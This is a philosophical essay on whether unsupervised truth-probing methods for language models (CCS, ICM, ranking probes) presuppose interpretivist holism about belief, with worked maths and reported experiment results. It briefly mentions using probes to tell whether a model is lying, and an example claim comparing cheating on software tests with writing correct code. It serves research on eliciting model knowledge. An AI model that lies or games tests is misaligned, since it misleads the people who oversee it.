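The holist's step from "some" to "all" can also be reversed. If no principled line separates the inferences that fix content from the rest, perhaps no inferences fix it. Fodor and Lepore, who are sympathetic to atomism, conclude after examining Dennett's arguments that "one might as well be an atomistic Intentional Realist", meaning an atomist who takes beliefs to be real states. Block's point about baldness also works against the reversed argument. The dispute matters less for the rationality requirement than one might expect, since (c) doesn't require a principled line between the inferences that fix content and the rest.

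Fodor and Lepore also attack (c) directly. Dennett had argued that unless we assume people draw the consequences of their beliefs, we can't rule out their doing something utterly stupid, and so can't predict anything. Fodor and Lepore reply that attributing beliefs would still be useful if people drew the obvious conclusion only 87% of the time. They add that we often predict irrational behaviour. If a chess player always falls for knight forks (a knight attacking two pieces at once), we can set one and expect it to work, even if we don't know what is wrong with his planning. In general, they say, prediction needs a reliable connection between mental states and behaviour, but not necessarily a rational one.

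This is a good objection to perfect closure, but (c) only requires subjects to be *largely* rational, and 87% would presumably be enough. The chess example also assumes some rationality, because we can only expect the fork to work if we suppose that the player knows how the knight moves, wants to keep his pieces and is trying to win. Fodor and Lepore anticipate this reply and say that somebody needs to argue for it. Davidson's remarks about confusion are at least the start of an argument. If the player's moves made no sense in general, we couldn't say that he had overlooked a fork, or even that he was playing chess.

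Dennett also appeals to natural selection, which he expects to favour creatures that believe truths. Fodor and Lepore answer that this would make the truth of our beliefs a discovery about our evolutionary history. The same point applies to Burns's suggestion that models come to represent truth because doing so helps them predict text. If training makes a model's internal states coherent, that fact about training gives researchers some reason to look for coherent states, but it doesn't make coherence a condition of having beliefs.

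Fodor and Lepore's most awkward example for the interpretivist is the "shmelief". Suppose that beliefs are, by definition, mostly true or rational. Shmeliefs have the same contents as beliefs and do the same work, but without that guarantee. Fodor and Lepore ask what entitles anyone to say that people have beliefs rather than shmeliefs. The interpretivist can't answer by appealing to the definition, and has to argue that a state couldn't be about anything unless it belonged to a mostly rational set.

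Davidson's argument gives fairly good reason to think that a totally confused subject has no beliefs, but little reason to think that a subject who contradicts himself on a third of all topics has no beliefs about the rest. For many practical purposes, the difference between beliefs and shmeliefs wouldn't matter. Someone who wants to know whether a model is lying, for example, would be satisfied with finding its shmeliefs.

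### How much rationality?

No finite thinker can be fully consistent. A truth table checks beliefs for contradictions by going through every combination of true and false. For 100 logically independent beliefs, there are $2^{100}$ combinations, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. At a billion combinations a second, the check would take roughly 40 trillion years, and people have far more than 100 beliefs. Faster methods exist for many sets of sentences, but none would let anyone keep all their opinions consistent.

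Christopher Cherniak argues in *Minimal Rationality* (1986), which Dennett cites, that an agent must make some of the useful inferences open to it and remove some of the inconsistencies that arise, but needn't manage all of them. Dennett's standard is close to this in practice, since he requires only enough rationality to reach the implications that matter for what the system does next. Weakening (c) in this way makes it much more believable but also vague, because it no longer specifies any particular inference that a believer must get right. A believer could even sometimes fail to give a statement and its negation opposite verdicts, provided such failures weren't typical.

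Another way to accommodate contradictions is to divide the mind. In her introduction to Davidson's *Problems of Rationality* (2004), Marcia Cavell explains that he distinguished believing a contradiction from holding two contradictory beliefs and keeping them apart. He ruled out only the first, at least when the contradiction is obvious. Jackman quotes him as saying that nothing a person did could justify attributing an obviously contradictory belief to them. To explain self-deception, Davidson supposed that one mind can contain several partly independent structures of beliefs, desires and memories, each mostly coherent.

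In *Interpretivism and norms*, Curry (2020) describes a parishioner who recites the creed at mass every Sunday but says at Bible study that she is "not so sure about the whole Easter thing." Perhaps one part of her mind contains a belief in the resurrection and another part doesn't, and different settings draw on different parts.

If an interpreter may remove any contradiction by dividing a mind into more fragments, she can make anybody coherent. In the extreme case, each fragment would contain one belief and could never conflict with itself, so (c) would exclude nothing. A defender of fragments therefore seems to need something like (a) for each one, requiring it to be large enough that its coherence is not trivial.

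### Whose interpretation?

Byrne and Curry object to the interpreter rather than to the web. Byrne defines interpretivism as the claim that we can know, without empirical investigation, that every statement of the following form is true:

$$x \text{ believes that } p \iff \text{a suitably informed ideal interpreter would attribute to } x \text{ the belief that } p$$

The interpreter can't know at the start what $x$ believes, since that would make the claim trivial. Byrne then describes someone who glimpses a rabbit on a walk through a forest, thinks about it for a moment, gives no outward sign and soon forgets it. This person plainly believed that there was a rabbit ahead, but an interpreter who knew only what the walker actually did would have no grounds for saying so. Byrne argues that letting the interpreter look inside the walker's head wouldn't fix the definition. Even if a light marked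 "rabbit" came on in the walker's brain at the right moment, the interpreter would need empirical knowledge to be sure that this light went with the belief.

The natural fix is to tell the interpreter what the walker *would* have done. For instance, he might have reported the sighting if he had met a rabbit hunter just afterwards. Byrne objects that real interpreters don't know vast amounts about things that never happened. That is true of people watching other people, but less true of someone studying a language model, who can stop the model at a given point, ask it one question, then rerun it from the same point with a different question.

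Even if the objection succeeds, it doesn't refute (a), (b) or (c). Byrne grants that Davidson and Dennett have many insights about the mind and wants to separate these from the claim about the ideal interpreter. Lewis's constraints show how to keep the rationality requirement without the interpreter. Davidson may not have held the view as Byrne states it, since Byrne quotes him as denying that he ever argued that every language is open to radical interpretation. None of this affects the charge that truth probing is circular, because that charge depends on (c) and not on the definition.

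Curry accepts that belief is relative to interpretation but denies that a single standard governs interpretation. In his example, a priest and a deacon know everything about a parishioner's behaviour and feelings, and still disagree about whether she believes in the resurrection. The deacon goes by what she says at Bible study and concludes that she doesn't. The priest thinks that taking part in the life of the church is the surest sign of faith, and concludes that she does. Davidson would say that the right interpretation is the one that makes her most intelligible as a rational agent, and Dennett would say that it is the one that best predicts what she does. Curry cites evidence that ordinary people follow neither rule consistently, and that their standards vary across cultures.

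He thinks interpretivists must therefore either give up the idea that any norm is built into belief or accept a long list of norms that apply in different contexts. Either way, what the parishioner believes may depend on who is asking. Davidson would answer that the priest and the deacon can argue only because they share a world in which one of them is wrong. That seems too quick here, because they agree on all the evidence and neither has obviously made a mistake. But accepting many norms doesn't require accepting every norm. Both men assume that her words mean what they usually mean and that most of her behaviour makes sense, though they give more weight to different parts of it. If that is typical, Curry's argument counts more against a precise, universal standard of rationality than against the vague one in (c).

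Curry also proposes a compromise that distinguishes attitudes of belief, which people attribute to one another in everyday life, from cognitive states of belief, which scientists study inside a system. On this view, interpretation determines only the attitudes. Truth probes are aimed at the states, and whether those have to be coherent would be an empirical question.

### What a language model would need

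According to thesis (a), a system must have many beliefs to have any, so one with a stable view about capital cities and nothing else wouldn't have beliefs even about those. Large language models answer questions about almost everything, so they would probably meet this condition if any of their internal states are candidates for belief. But finding one such state wouldn't be enough to show that they meet it.

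If (b) is right, a researcher can't work out what an internal state represents by studying it in isolation. Suppose a state in a model appears to represent that Paris is in France, and an intervention changes it so that the model answers "Italy" when asked which country Paris is in. On a moderate version of (b), other answers should change too, such as which language most Parisians speak or whether a train from Paris to Lyon crosses a border. If nothing else changed, the state would look more like a stored reply to one question than a belief. The strongest version would be very hard to test, because every intervention would slightly alter the content of all the model's other beliefs, so the researcher would have no unchanged belief to compare against.

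It is harder to say what (c) requires. The model should mostly avoid contradicting itself, but it should also draw obvious conclusions and give up claims when it meets evidence against them. Cherniak's version would allow a fair number of failures. Davidson's idea of a divided mind might allow more, since a model that affirmed something when prompted in English and denied it when prompted in Chinese could have two sets of beliefs, each coherent. The interpreter could also tell which sentences the German speaker accepted as true, which is harder with a language model because it will produce opposite statements depending on the prompt. A working truth probe could provide evidence of which sentences the model accepts as true.

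However, Davidson thought that belief requires more than coherence. According to Cavell, he argued in "Turing's Test", collected in *Problems of Rationality*, that a typed conversation can show that a computer has mastered a language's syntax, but gives no reason to think that the computer means anything. To mean something, it would need a history of dealing with other speakers and with the objects they talk about. By that standard, a model trained only on text could be coherent on every subject and still have no beliefs.

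## How much of a web do the consistency constraints assume?

Consistency constraints differ in how much of a web they assume. For Davidson, a believer must have a great many attitudes that depend on one another for their content and mostly make sense together. The consistency term in CCS only requires the probabilities assigned to a statement and its negation to add up to 1. Other methods require much more, and in the most demanding one, the score for each verdict depends on all the other verdicts.

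### One pair at a time

Suppose a researcher runs CCS on three questions: whether Paris is in France, whether France is in Europe, and whether Paris is in Europe. I will call a labelling sharp if the probe gives 1 to one text in each contrast pair and 0 to the other. Each pair can go either way, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 sharp labellings. One has "yes" for all three questions. Another has "yes" for the first two and "no" for the third, which places Paris in France and France in Europe, but Paris outside Europe. All eight have a CCS loss of zero, because the loss only compares the two outputs within each pair. In general, $n$ pairs allow $2^n$ sharp labellings, all with the lowest possible loss.

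Farquhar and colleagues state this as a theorem, and the proof is short. Let $h$ be any rule that assigns 1 or 0 to every question. It could be the correct answer, but it could also be whether the question contains an even number of letters. Now take a probe that outputs $h(q_i)$ for the "Yes" text and $1 - h(q_i)$ for the "No" text, and put those outputs into the two terms:

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \big[h(q_i) - (1 - (1 - h(q_i)))\big]^2 = 0$$

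$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{h(q_i),\, 1 - h(q_i)\}^2 = 0$$

The consistency term is zero because $1 - (1 - h)$ equals $h$. The confidence term is zero because either $h$ or $1 - h$ is always 0. The probe's answer is the average of $h$ and $1 - (1 - h)$, which is also $h$. So a probe that reports whether the number of letters is even has a loss of zero.

That probe outputs exact zeros and ones, which a sigmoid can't do. A further theorem covers realistic probes. It takes any probe and any list of yes-or-no answers, and replaces both of the probe's outputs with one minus their value wherever its answer differs from the list. Making this swap on every question produces the probe's mirror image, but the corrected loss stays the same even if the swap is made on only some questions. So for every probe that is right 90% of the time, there is another function with exactly the same loss that is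 right half the time, or that matches any other chosen list of answers.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that although the functions exist, training may never find them, and a probe made of weights and a sigmoid may be unable to express them. For example, whether a question has an even number of letters may not correspond to any direction in activation space.

Requiring the probe to be linear may exclude almost no labellings of a small training set. With 4,096 numbers in each activation, as in Llama-3.1-8B, and up to about 2,000 pairs, the centred activations can be linearly independent, except that each set must average zero. If they are, then for every sharp labelling with at least one yes and one no, some choice of weights brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero. Linearity excludes more on new questions, because the weights are fixed by then. Which probe the training reaches depends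 on things like the prompt, the optimiser and the features that stand out in the activations, and Farquhar and colleagues know of no robust argument that any of these favours knowledge.

A constraint this weak is compatible with atomism, since it relates the belief that Paris is in France only to its own negation. These may not even be two beliefs. On one natural view, assigning probability 0.9 to Paris being in France and 0.1 to its not being there is a single opinion described in two ways. The consistency term would then check that the two descriptions agree, much like checking a thermometer's Celsius scale against its Fahrenheit scale.

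Counting two beliefs instead gives a very modest molecularism, in which the fixed set contains the belief's negation and perhaps the inferences that give "not" its meaning. A holist might object that a word only means "not" if the model handles it that way across many sentences, as the German speaker does with "nicht". That may be right about how a model comes to understand its input, but CCS doesn't check how the model handles the word across sentences. A researcher can compute the loss on a single pair, and adding a thousand others leaves that pair's contribution unchanged. So the method doesn't assume that a believer has many beliefs or that their contents depend on each other, and it takes only one rule from the demand for rationality.

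### What full coherence would add

Probabilistic coherence is much more demanding. Suppose someone gives 0.7 to A, that it will rain tomorrow, and 0.6 to B, that the train will be late. Imagine 100 equally likely ways for tomorrow to go. It rains in 70 of them and the train is late in 60. Those numbers add up to 130, so the two groups must overlap in at least 30 cases, and they can't overlap in more than 60. The credence in "A and B" must therefore lie between 0.3 and 0.6:

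$$\max(0,\; 0.7 + 0.6 - 1) \;\le\; P(A \text{ and } B) \;\le\; \min(0.7,\; 0.6)$$

The rule for negation permits a credence of 0.9 that A and B will both happen, as long as the credence that they won't both happen is 0.1. But this would be a mistake, since rain and a late train can't be more likely than rain. A person with these credences would think it fair to pay 90 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if both things happen, and to sell for 70 cents a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. After both deals they have lost 20 cents, and they can't win it back whatever happens tomorrow.

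CCS cannot detect the mistake. Giving 0.9 to the conjunction and 0.1 to its negation produces a loss of only 0.01, which is lower than the losses of 0.09 and 0.16 for the reasonable opinions about rain and the train.

The difference grows quickly with the number of statements. Using "and", "or" and "not", we can build 14 statements from A and B that differ in meaning and are neither always true nor always false. They form seven pairs of a statement and its negation. The negation rule leaves seven credences free, one for each pair, and allows $2^7 = 128$ sharp labellings. Full coherence leaves only three free. For example, credences of 0.7 for rain, 0.6 for a late train and 0.5 for both determine all the others, including 0.2 for rain without a late train, 0.1 for a late train without rain and 0.2 for neither. Only four of the 128 sharp labellings are coherent, one for each combination of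 A and B being true or false.

This starts to look like a web, because a change to one credence can force changes to many others. But every coherent assignment still satisfies the constraints, and coherence gives no reason to prefer any of the four. With 20 independent statements, there would be about a million coherent sharp labellings. Only one would match the facts, and many of the others would be mostly false.

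Farquhar and colleagues expect this problem to affect any method that adds further consistency properties. A model that predicts internet text would benefit from representing what various political groups, cultures and superstitious people believe. If those people's beliefs are reasonably coherent, a representation of them will be too. More consistency rules would exclude features like whether the number of letters is even, but not the opinions of an imaginary flat-earther whose beliefs are coherent.

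Coherence can't determine what a state is *about* either. If you swap rain and the late train throughout a coherent set of credences, so that "rain without a late train" becomes "a late train without rain", the result is just as coherent. In practice, researchers avoid this problem by writing the sentences themselves, so they know which activation goes with which sentence and which sentence is the conjunction of which others.

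Davidson had a different remedy. His interpreter also assumes that the speaker is mostly right about their surroundings. In both cases, something other than coherence gives beliefs their content. Someone could require a probe's outputs to be fully coherent, and so assume a good deal about rationality, while thinking that each belief gets its content independently of the others.

### Rankings

*Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models* (Stoehr, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) extends CCS from yes-or-no questions to rankings, such as countries by size or product reviews by how favourable they are. The simplest version turns each ranking into contrast pairs ("Is Russia larger than Canada? Yes" and "Is Russia larger than Canada? No") and trains an ordinary CCS probe on them.

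These pairs don't capture the transitivity of rankings. If Russia is larger than Canada, and Canada is larger than Brazil, then Russia is larger than Brazil. A probe that checks each comparison only against its own negation could label the first two claims true and still rank Brazil above Russia, which would make the ranking circular. The comparisons among three countries have eight possible sets of answers, two of which are circular. With eight countries there are 28 comparisons and $2^{28}$, or about 268 million, possible sets of answers, of which only 40,320 are proper rankings.

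To deal with circles, Stoehr and colleagues propose a loss that takes in the whole list. The probe gives each item a row of numbers, and the number of ones in the row is its rank. This is the result they want for the numbers 1, 10, 100 and 1,000:

| Item | Rank at least 1 | Rank at least 2 | Rank at least 3 | Rank at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
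| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The consistency term compares the column totals with 4, 3, 2 and 1, and a confidence term pushes every entry towards 0 or 1. If the probe put both 1,000 and 100 in the top rank, the last column would add up to 2 instead of 1, although neither row is faulty by itself. The error appears only when the rows are taken together, which makes the constraint more holistic in form than anything in CCS.

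The web is still small, because the constraint concerns only one relation on one list. A molecularist could say that nobody understands "larger than" without grasping that it can't go round in a circle. All 24 orders of the four numbers also produce the right totals, including alphabetical order. Several of Stoehr and colleagues' other versions already prevent circles more simply, by giving each item one score from a text like "The size of Canada is" followed by a blank. Sorting by score can't produce a circle, whatever the probe's training loss, because numbers are already ordered.

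On six datasets, their probes ranked items better than prompts did for two small models, DeBERTa and GPT-2, and at least as well for the much larger MPT-7B. The probe that did best on average used a loss that compares three items at a time, not the list-wide loss.

### Labels that predict each other

Internal coherence maximization (ICM), introduced in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, comes closest to assuming a web of beliefs. It uses the model's output probabilities and doesn't look for a direction in the activations, so it isn't a truth probe. This newer label-free method outscored CCS by wide margins on TruthfulQA and GSM8K.

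The researcher starts with a set of unlabelled claims, and the aim is to mark each one true or false. To score a complete set of labels $D$, the researcher takes one claim $x_i$, shows the model all the other claims with their labels, and records the probability it assigns to the label $y_i$. Repeating this for every claim and adding up the logarithms gives the mutual predictability of the set. The full score subtracts a count of contradictions, $I(D)$:

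$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\; D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big) \;-\; I(D)$$

The weight $\alpha$ usually starts at 50. The contradictions are simple: two different answers to the same problem are both marked right, or response A is marked better than response B and B better than A. Without the count of contradictions, marking every claim "true" could score highly, because a long row of "true" labels makes the next one very easy to predict.

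An example from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* has two pairs of opposing claims. One pair is about whether lying or honesty is more harmless, and the other is about whether cheating on software tests or writing correct code is more harmless. The rule against contradictions allows only one claim in each pair to be true, which leaves four labellings. Mutual predictability is supposed to select among these, because a model that has seen honesty labelled as more harmless than lying will predict the label that favours correct code.

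Thousands of claims have too many possible labellings to try them all, so the procedure starts with about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time. It repairs any contradiction a new label causes, keeps changes that raise the score, and occasionally keeps one that lowers it to avoid getting stuck at a local maximum.

In the published results for both TruthfulQA and GSM8K, a model trained on ICM's labels came within 1.1 percentage points of one trained on the correct labels. On Alpaca, where the task is to judge which of two responses is more helpful and harmless, ICM reached 68.0%, compared with 65.5% from training on ordinary annotators' labels and 53.0% from CCS. ICM also labelled 5,000 comparisons for training a version of the Claude 4 Sonnet assistant, which scored about as well on average as one trained with human labels.

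*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* credits mostly mutual predictability for this success, and suggests that it enforces subtle probabilistic consistencies that no simple logical check could capture. If so, ICM would be good evidence that a wide web of relations helps to find the truth. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, give reasons to doubt it. They left out the search for mutually predictable labels and tried cheaper tricks. Just showing the model a few examples with *random* labels closed between 53% and 93% of the gap between asking it cold and showing it many correctly labelled examples. Presumably the examples told the model what kind of task it was facing. A method that fed the model's answers back to it as examples, and removed contradictions in between, closed 83% to 100% of the gap. (Feeding answers back may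 raise mutual predictability indirectly, so this doesn't show that it is useless.)

The TruthfulQA result has a more specific problem because, according to Shrivastava and colleagues, the consistency rule for that dataset used the correct labels. One question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host a national government, and the suggested answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. All four have the same label in the benchmark, so the rule requires a search to accept or reject them together. A model that can identify Rome as wrong therefore gets the other three right too, even if it has no information about them.

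Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM with its official code. On Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the procedure had labelled all 256 claims. Someone without the correct labels wouldn't know when to stop. A commenter on *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* who had been replicating the paper likewise found that consistency mattered much more.

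Methods related to ICM do worse on less favorable data. Canavan and colleagues tested the feedback method as a substitute for ICM that needs less compute, alongside CCS and other probes. When they added to each mathematics problem a sentence in which a professor endorsed one of two solutions at random, most methods lost more than ten points of accuracy. Adding extra punctuation lowered most methods' accuracy by less than five points. When the task was to judge whether politicians' statements were factually correct, almost every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

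Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) also mixed mathematics problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. They hoped a method would be confident about the mathematics and uncertain about the politics, but every label-free method was about as confident about one as the other. In their summary of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, they report that the feedback method marked all the politically liberal answers as correct.

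### Is predictability a reason?

The political result shows why the difference between mutual predictability and rational support matters. We can often guess what someone thinks about income tax from what they think about gun control, but an opinion about guns is hardly a *reason* for an opinion about tax. The labels that the feedback method settled on fit together in this way, like the positions in a party's platform. Interpretivists who require a largely rational web have in mind beliefs that support one another, as the belief that it has rained supports the expectation that the street will be wet.

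*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) analyses a score closely related to ICM's. To compute it, one takes the answers in order and adds up the logarithm of each answer's probability given the ones before it. The total is the logarithm of the probability of the whole set. With the sign reversed, it is also roughly the number of bits needed to encode the set. In the paper's sense, a set of answers is coherent if the model can compress it.

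Their own example is about sauces. Suppose 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and nobody puts it on only one of them. Another 17.5% put mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries. Mayonnaise isn't the most popular choice for either food. On burgers, for example, mustard leads it by 35% to 30%. But the pair "mayonnaise, mayonnaise" has a coherence of $\log_2 0.3 \approx -1.74$, while "mustard, ketchup" has $\log_2 0.175 \approx -2.51$. Mayonnaise on both is therefore more coherent, but nobody would call it more rational, because the relation here is purely statistical.

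ICM's mutual predictability instead scores each answer by its probability given *all* the others, not only the earlier ones. In the sauce example, someone who has mayonnaise on one food certainly has it on the other, so both conditional probabilities are 1, both logarithms are 0, and the pair gets the highest possible score. It would get the same score if only one person in a hundred liked mayonnaise, whereas the coherence that Qiu and colleagues define would fall to about −6.6. A set of answers that support each other perfectly can therefore get the highest score from mutual predictability however unlikely the set was to begin with. There is an old objection of this kind to the view that beliefs are justified by fitting together, which is that a good fairy tale fits together too. Qiu and colleagues mention a similar worry about circularity in debates over reflective equilibrium, John Rawls's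 procedure of adjusting general principles and particular judgements until they agree.

Statistical and rational relations overlap, though, because much good reasoning is about whether one thing makes another more probable. For someone with sensible expectations, one belief supports another exactly when it makes the other more likely. If a model had sensible expectations, its predictions would reflect these relations of support, as well as entailments that nobody had written down as rules. This is probably the best argument for the claim that mutual predictability captures subtle consistencies.

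But it makes the rationality of the web depend on the quality of the model's expectations, which come from text that people happened to write. Qiu and colleagues, who hold that the supervision is already in the pretrained model, make accuracy depend on those expectations too. They prove that choosing coherent answers raises a guaranteed minimum accuracy when the model's prior expectations are close to the process that generates the correct answers. Their guarantee also uses some labelled examples.

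*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* tests a case where those expectations don't match the researcher's rule. The task was to pick the better of two poems, and the researchers counted whichever one mentioned the sun as better. The rule is easy to follow, but ICM did no better than chance, presumably because the model was more likely to judge poems by other standards.

In ICM, each label's score depends on all the other labels, but the meanings of the labels stay fixed. For example, the claim that honesty is more harmless than lying has the same content whether the procedure marks it true or false. This is holism about evidence, which an atomist about content can accept, so it doesn't support the view that these methods presuppose holism about belief.

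### One line for every question

The CCS loss treats each pair separately, which makes CCS look atomistic, but the probe connects the pairs by using the same weights for all of them.

A small example shows how strongly a shared probe can connect the answers to different questions. A CCS probe's answer depends only on the difference between the two activations in a pair. Suppose each difference had only two numbers, so that ten questions gave ten points on a plane, and the probe answered "yes" for the points on one side of a line through the centre. As the line turns through a full circle, each point changes sides twice, so at most 20 different sets of answers are possible. If each question could be answered independently, there would be 1,024. With thousands of numbers in each activation and only a few hundred questions, sharing a probe can rule out almost no sets of answers, but it rules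 out a larger share as the number of questions grows.

The line links questions by the positions of their activations, whether or not the questions are logically related. Let the differences for "Are cats mammals?" and "Is the Earth round?" be (2, 1) and (1, 3), and suppose that the difference for a third question is their sum, (3, 4). Whatever the weights, the probe's total for the third question is then the sum of the other two totals. If the probe outputs "yes" for the questions about cats and the Earth, it has to output "yes" for the third, even if that question is whether Paris is in Asia. Yet it can still give inconsistent answers to the three questions about Paris, France and Europe, unless their activations happen to lie in the right places. Training might arrange a model's activations so that their positions reflect logical relations, but CCS doesn't assume this, and we would have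 to find it out by studying the model.

The shared line assumes that a model represents truth in the same way in sentences about cats, films and arithmetic. Herrmann and Levinstein list this uniformity as a requirement separate from coherence, which seems right. Representationalists can readily accept the assumption, since two sentences can share a belief box without being related. So the part of CCS that connects all the questions is closer to Fodor's picture of the mind than to Davidson's.

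### Confidence against coherence

The confidence term favours decisive outputs, but rationality doesn't always require decisiveness. A credence of 0.5 in a fair coin's landing heads is coherent, yet the term penalises it. The term can also lead CCS to assign a lower loss to an incoherent pair of outputs than to a coherent but less decisive pair. For a statement and its negation, outputs of 0.7 and 0.3 obey the negation rule and have a loss of 0.09, while outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 break the rule and have a loss of 0.05.

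When several questions are related, CCS's confidence term can favor incoherent answers over coherent ones. Suppose a lottery has three tickets, exactly one of which will win. A sensible person gives each ticket a one-in-three chance. If a probe output these credences, the term would be $(1/3)^2 \approx 0.11$ for each ticket. The probe could reduce all three values to zero by answering with certainty that each ticket will lose. Each answer is consistent with the probe's answer to its negation, but together they imply that no ticket will win.

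The term may be useful in training, but it is not part of the rationality that interpretivists require of a believer. A method that aimed to capture a coherent web of credences would have to drop the term or replace it with something that allows for uncertainty.

### Truth obeys negation, but do beliefs?

The remaining assumption is about what the two outputs measure. Truth obeys the negation rule whether or not anyone is rational, and a sufficiently accurate indicator of truth will mostly obey it too. If an indicator is right about 95% of sentences, and its errors on a sentence and on its negation are independent, it will give the two opposite verdicts in $0.95^2 + 0.05^2$, or about 90%, of cases. At 75% accuracy, this falls to about 63%. A researcher who only wants such an indicator can use the consistency term without any theory of belief.

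A subject can believe both a statement and its negation unless it is rational enough not to. A researcher who uses the consistency term as a guide to belief therefore has to assume that the model is at least that rational about the questions and phrasings in the experiment.

The phrase "representation of truth" obscures the difference between the logic of truth and standards for belief. Herrmann and Levinstein use it for a mechanism with which a model can tag a sentence as true or false, or with some level of confidence, and then use the tag in working out what to output. Because a tag is a state of the model, a model could tag both "Bats are blind" and "Bats are not blind" as true and rely on each tag in different conversations. Herrmann and Levinstein would say that such tags are less belief-like, because coherence is one of their requirements for belief, but that requirement is a standard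 for what should count as belief and doesn't follow from the logic of truth.

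## Does the consistency term decide which direction is found?

The charge of circularity depends on the assumption that CCS finds coherent directions because its loss penalises incoherent ones. Removing the consistency term from the loss tests this assumption. Accuracy often hardly changes, but in some settings it falls to near chance.

### Searching without the term

Burns and colleagues also tried a method with no penalty for inconsistency. For each contrast pair, they subtracted the centred activation of the "No" text from that of the "Yes" text. They then computed the top principal component of these differences, the direction along which they are most spread out, and answered each question by which side of zero its difference fell on along that direction. The two texts are almost identical except that one is true and the other false, so truth should account for much of the spread.

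The principal component method averaged 70.1% accuracy, against 71.2% for CCS. A third method, which looks for a direction along which the differences form two separate clusters, averaged 70.2%. On RoBERTa, the principal component method beat CCS by 65.7% to 62.1%. The averages exclude T0, the only model on which CCS had a large lead (77.6% to 65.3%). According to Farquhar and colleagues, Scott Emmons (2023) took these results to suggest that contrast pairs and standard unsupervised learning account for much of CCS's accuracy, and that the consistency loss may not be very important.

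Fry and colleagues got a similar result on other combinations of models and datasets, where the principal component scored 73.1% and CCS scored 71.1%. They also compared the directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for directions at right angles. CCS probes trained from different random starts had an average similarity of 0.78, but the similarity between CCS and the principal component was only 0.17, or about 80 degrees apart. So the choice of loss changed the direction a lot but changed the score only slightly.

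Two nearly perpendicular directions can be equally accurate because information about truth is spread over many directions. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger trained 20 CCS probes in sequence, each required to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. Average accuracy fell only slightly. On UnifiedQA, for example, it went from 92% for the first probe to 91% for the second. This could happen if, for example, a true statement moved the activation by the same amount along each of 20 axes. Any one axis would then be enough to detect truth, although a single diagonal direction would contain the whole signal. Roger found such a direction by subtracting the average activation of false statements from that of true ones. After he removed it from the activations, accuracy dropped to about 50%.

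Roger concluded that singling out the direction that corresponds to the model's beliefs would take at least 20 more bits of information. A member of the original team replied that this matters only if the directions disagree. If they all sort statements into true and false in roughly the same way, they are equivalent for most purposes. That seems right for someone who only wants answers from the probe, but less so for someone who wants to identify one particular state of the model as its belief.

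Roger also measured the loss on questions that the probes hadn't seen in training. On some datasets it was above 0.20, the loss of a probe that outputs 0.4 for every text. The probes often accepted or rejected both answers to a question, but usually gave the right answer the higher output, so their accuracy stayed high. Their accuracy therefore didn't come from having found something consistent.

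### Consistency inside the principal component

Farquhar and colleagues write that the principal-component method ignores the consistency structure of knowledge entirely. This isn't quite right. Let $X$ be the position of a pair's "Yes" text along some direction, and $Y$ the position of its "No" text, both after centring. The method looks for the direction with the largest variance of $X - Y$, and Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, expand that variance as follows, with $E$ for the average over all pairs:

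$$\mathrm{Var}(X - Y) = E[X^2] + E[Y^2] - 2E[XY]$$

The squares are large when the texts lie far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last part is positive when the two texts tend to lie on opposite sides of zero, which resembles consistency. Three invented directions show how these parts add up. For each direction, half the pairs have the first set of positions and half have the second.

| Positions of "Yes" and "No" | Squares | Opposition | Variance |
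|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −2) or (−2, 2) | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| (3, 3) or (−3, −3) | 18 | −18 | 0 |
| (5, 0) or (−5, 0) | 25 | 0 | 25 |

The method would never choose the direction with (3, 3), because the texts in each pair coincide, so it does reward opposition. But it would choose the direction with (5, 0), where the position of one text gives no information about the other's, over the perfectly consistent direction with (2, −2), because size can outweigh opposition. The near tie in 2022 was therefore between two methods that both favour consistency, and it can't show that consistency is irrelevant.

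### Training on one term at a time

Schouten and Bloem tested this more directly by training probes on Llama-2-7b with the full loss, with only the consistency term, and with only the confidence term, using 30 random starts each. They chose five datasets on which CCS already worked well.

| Dataset | Consistency alone | Confidence alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical comparisons | 66% | 100% | 100% |
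| Spanish translations | 64% | 96% | 99% |
| Cities | 70% | 98% | 99% |
| Amazon reviews | 67% | 94% | 93% |
| IMDB film reviews | 60% | 81% | 87% |

Probes trained with only the consistency term did about as well as the untrained probes in Fry and colleagues' tests, which averaged 64% on other models. Probes trained with only the confidence term did nearly as well as those trained with the full loss on everything except film reviews.

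Schouten and Bloem tested whether the consistency term failed only because it allows a probe to output 0.5 for every text. A probe can do that if its weights are all zero, so they fixed the length of the weight vector at 1. It can also do that if the weights point along a direction in which the training activations don't vary, so they removed those directions. The changes didn't help much, alone or together, and accuracy stayed between 58% and 77%.

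Their explanation is that a probe can also satisfy the consistency term with a direction along which the activations vary only a little. If the two texts in a pair have positions of 0.01 and 0.02 along such a direction, the sigmoid turns these into 0.5025 and 0.505, which add up to 1.0075, for a consistency loss of about 0.00006. Along a direction that separates true from false, the positions might be 2 and −1.5. The sigmoid turns these into 0.88 and 0.18, which add up to 1.06, for a loss of 0.004. The first direction has a loss about 70 times lower, although it contains no useful information.

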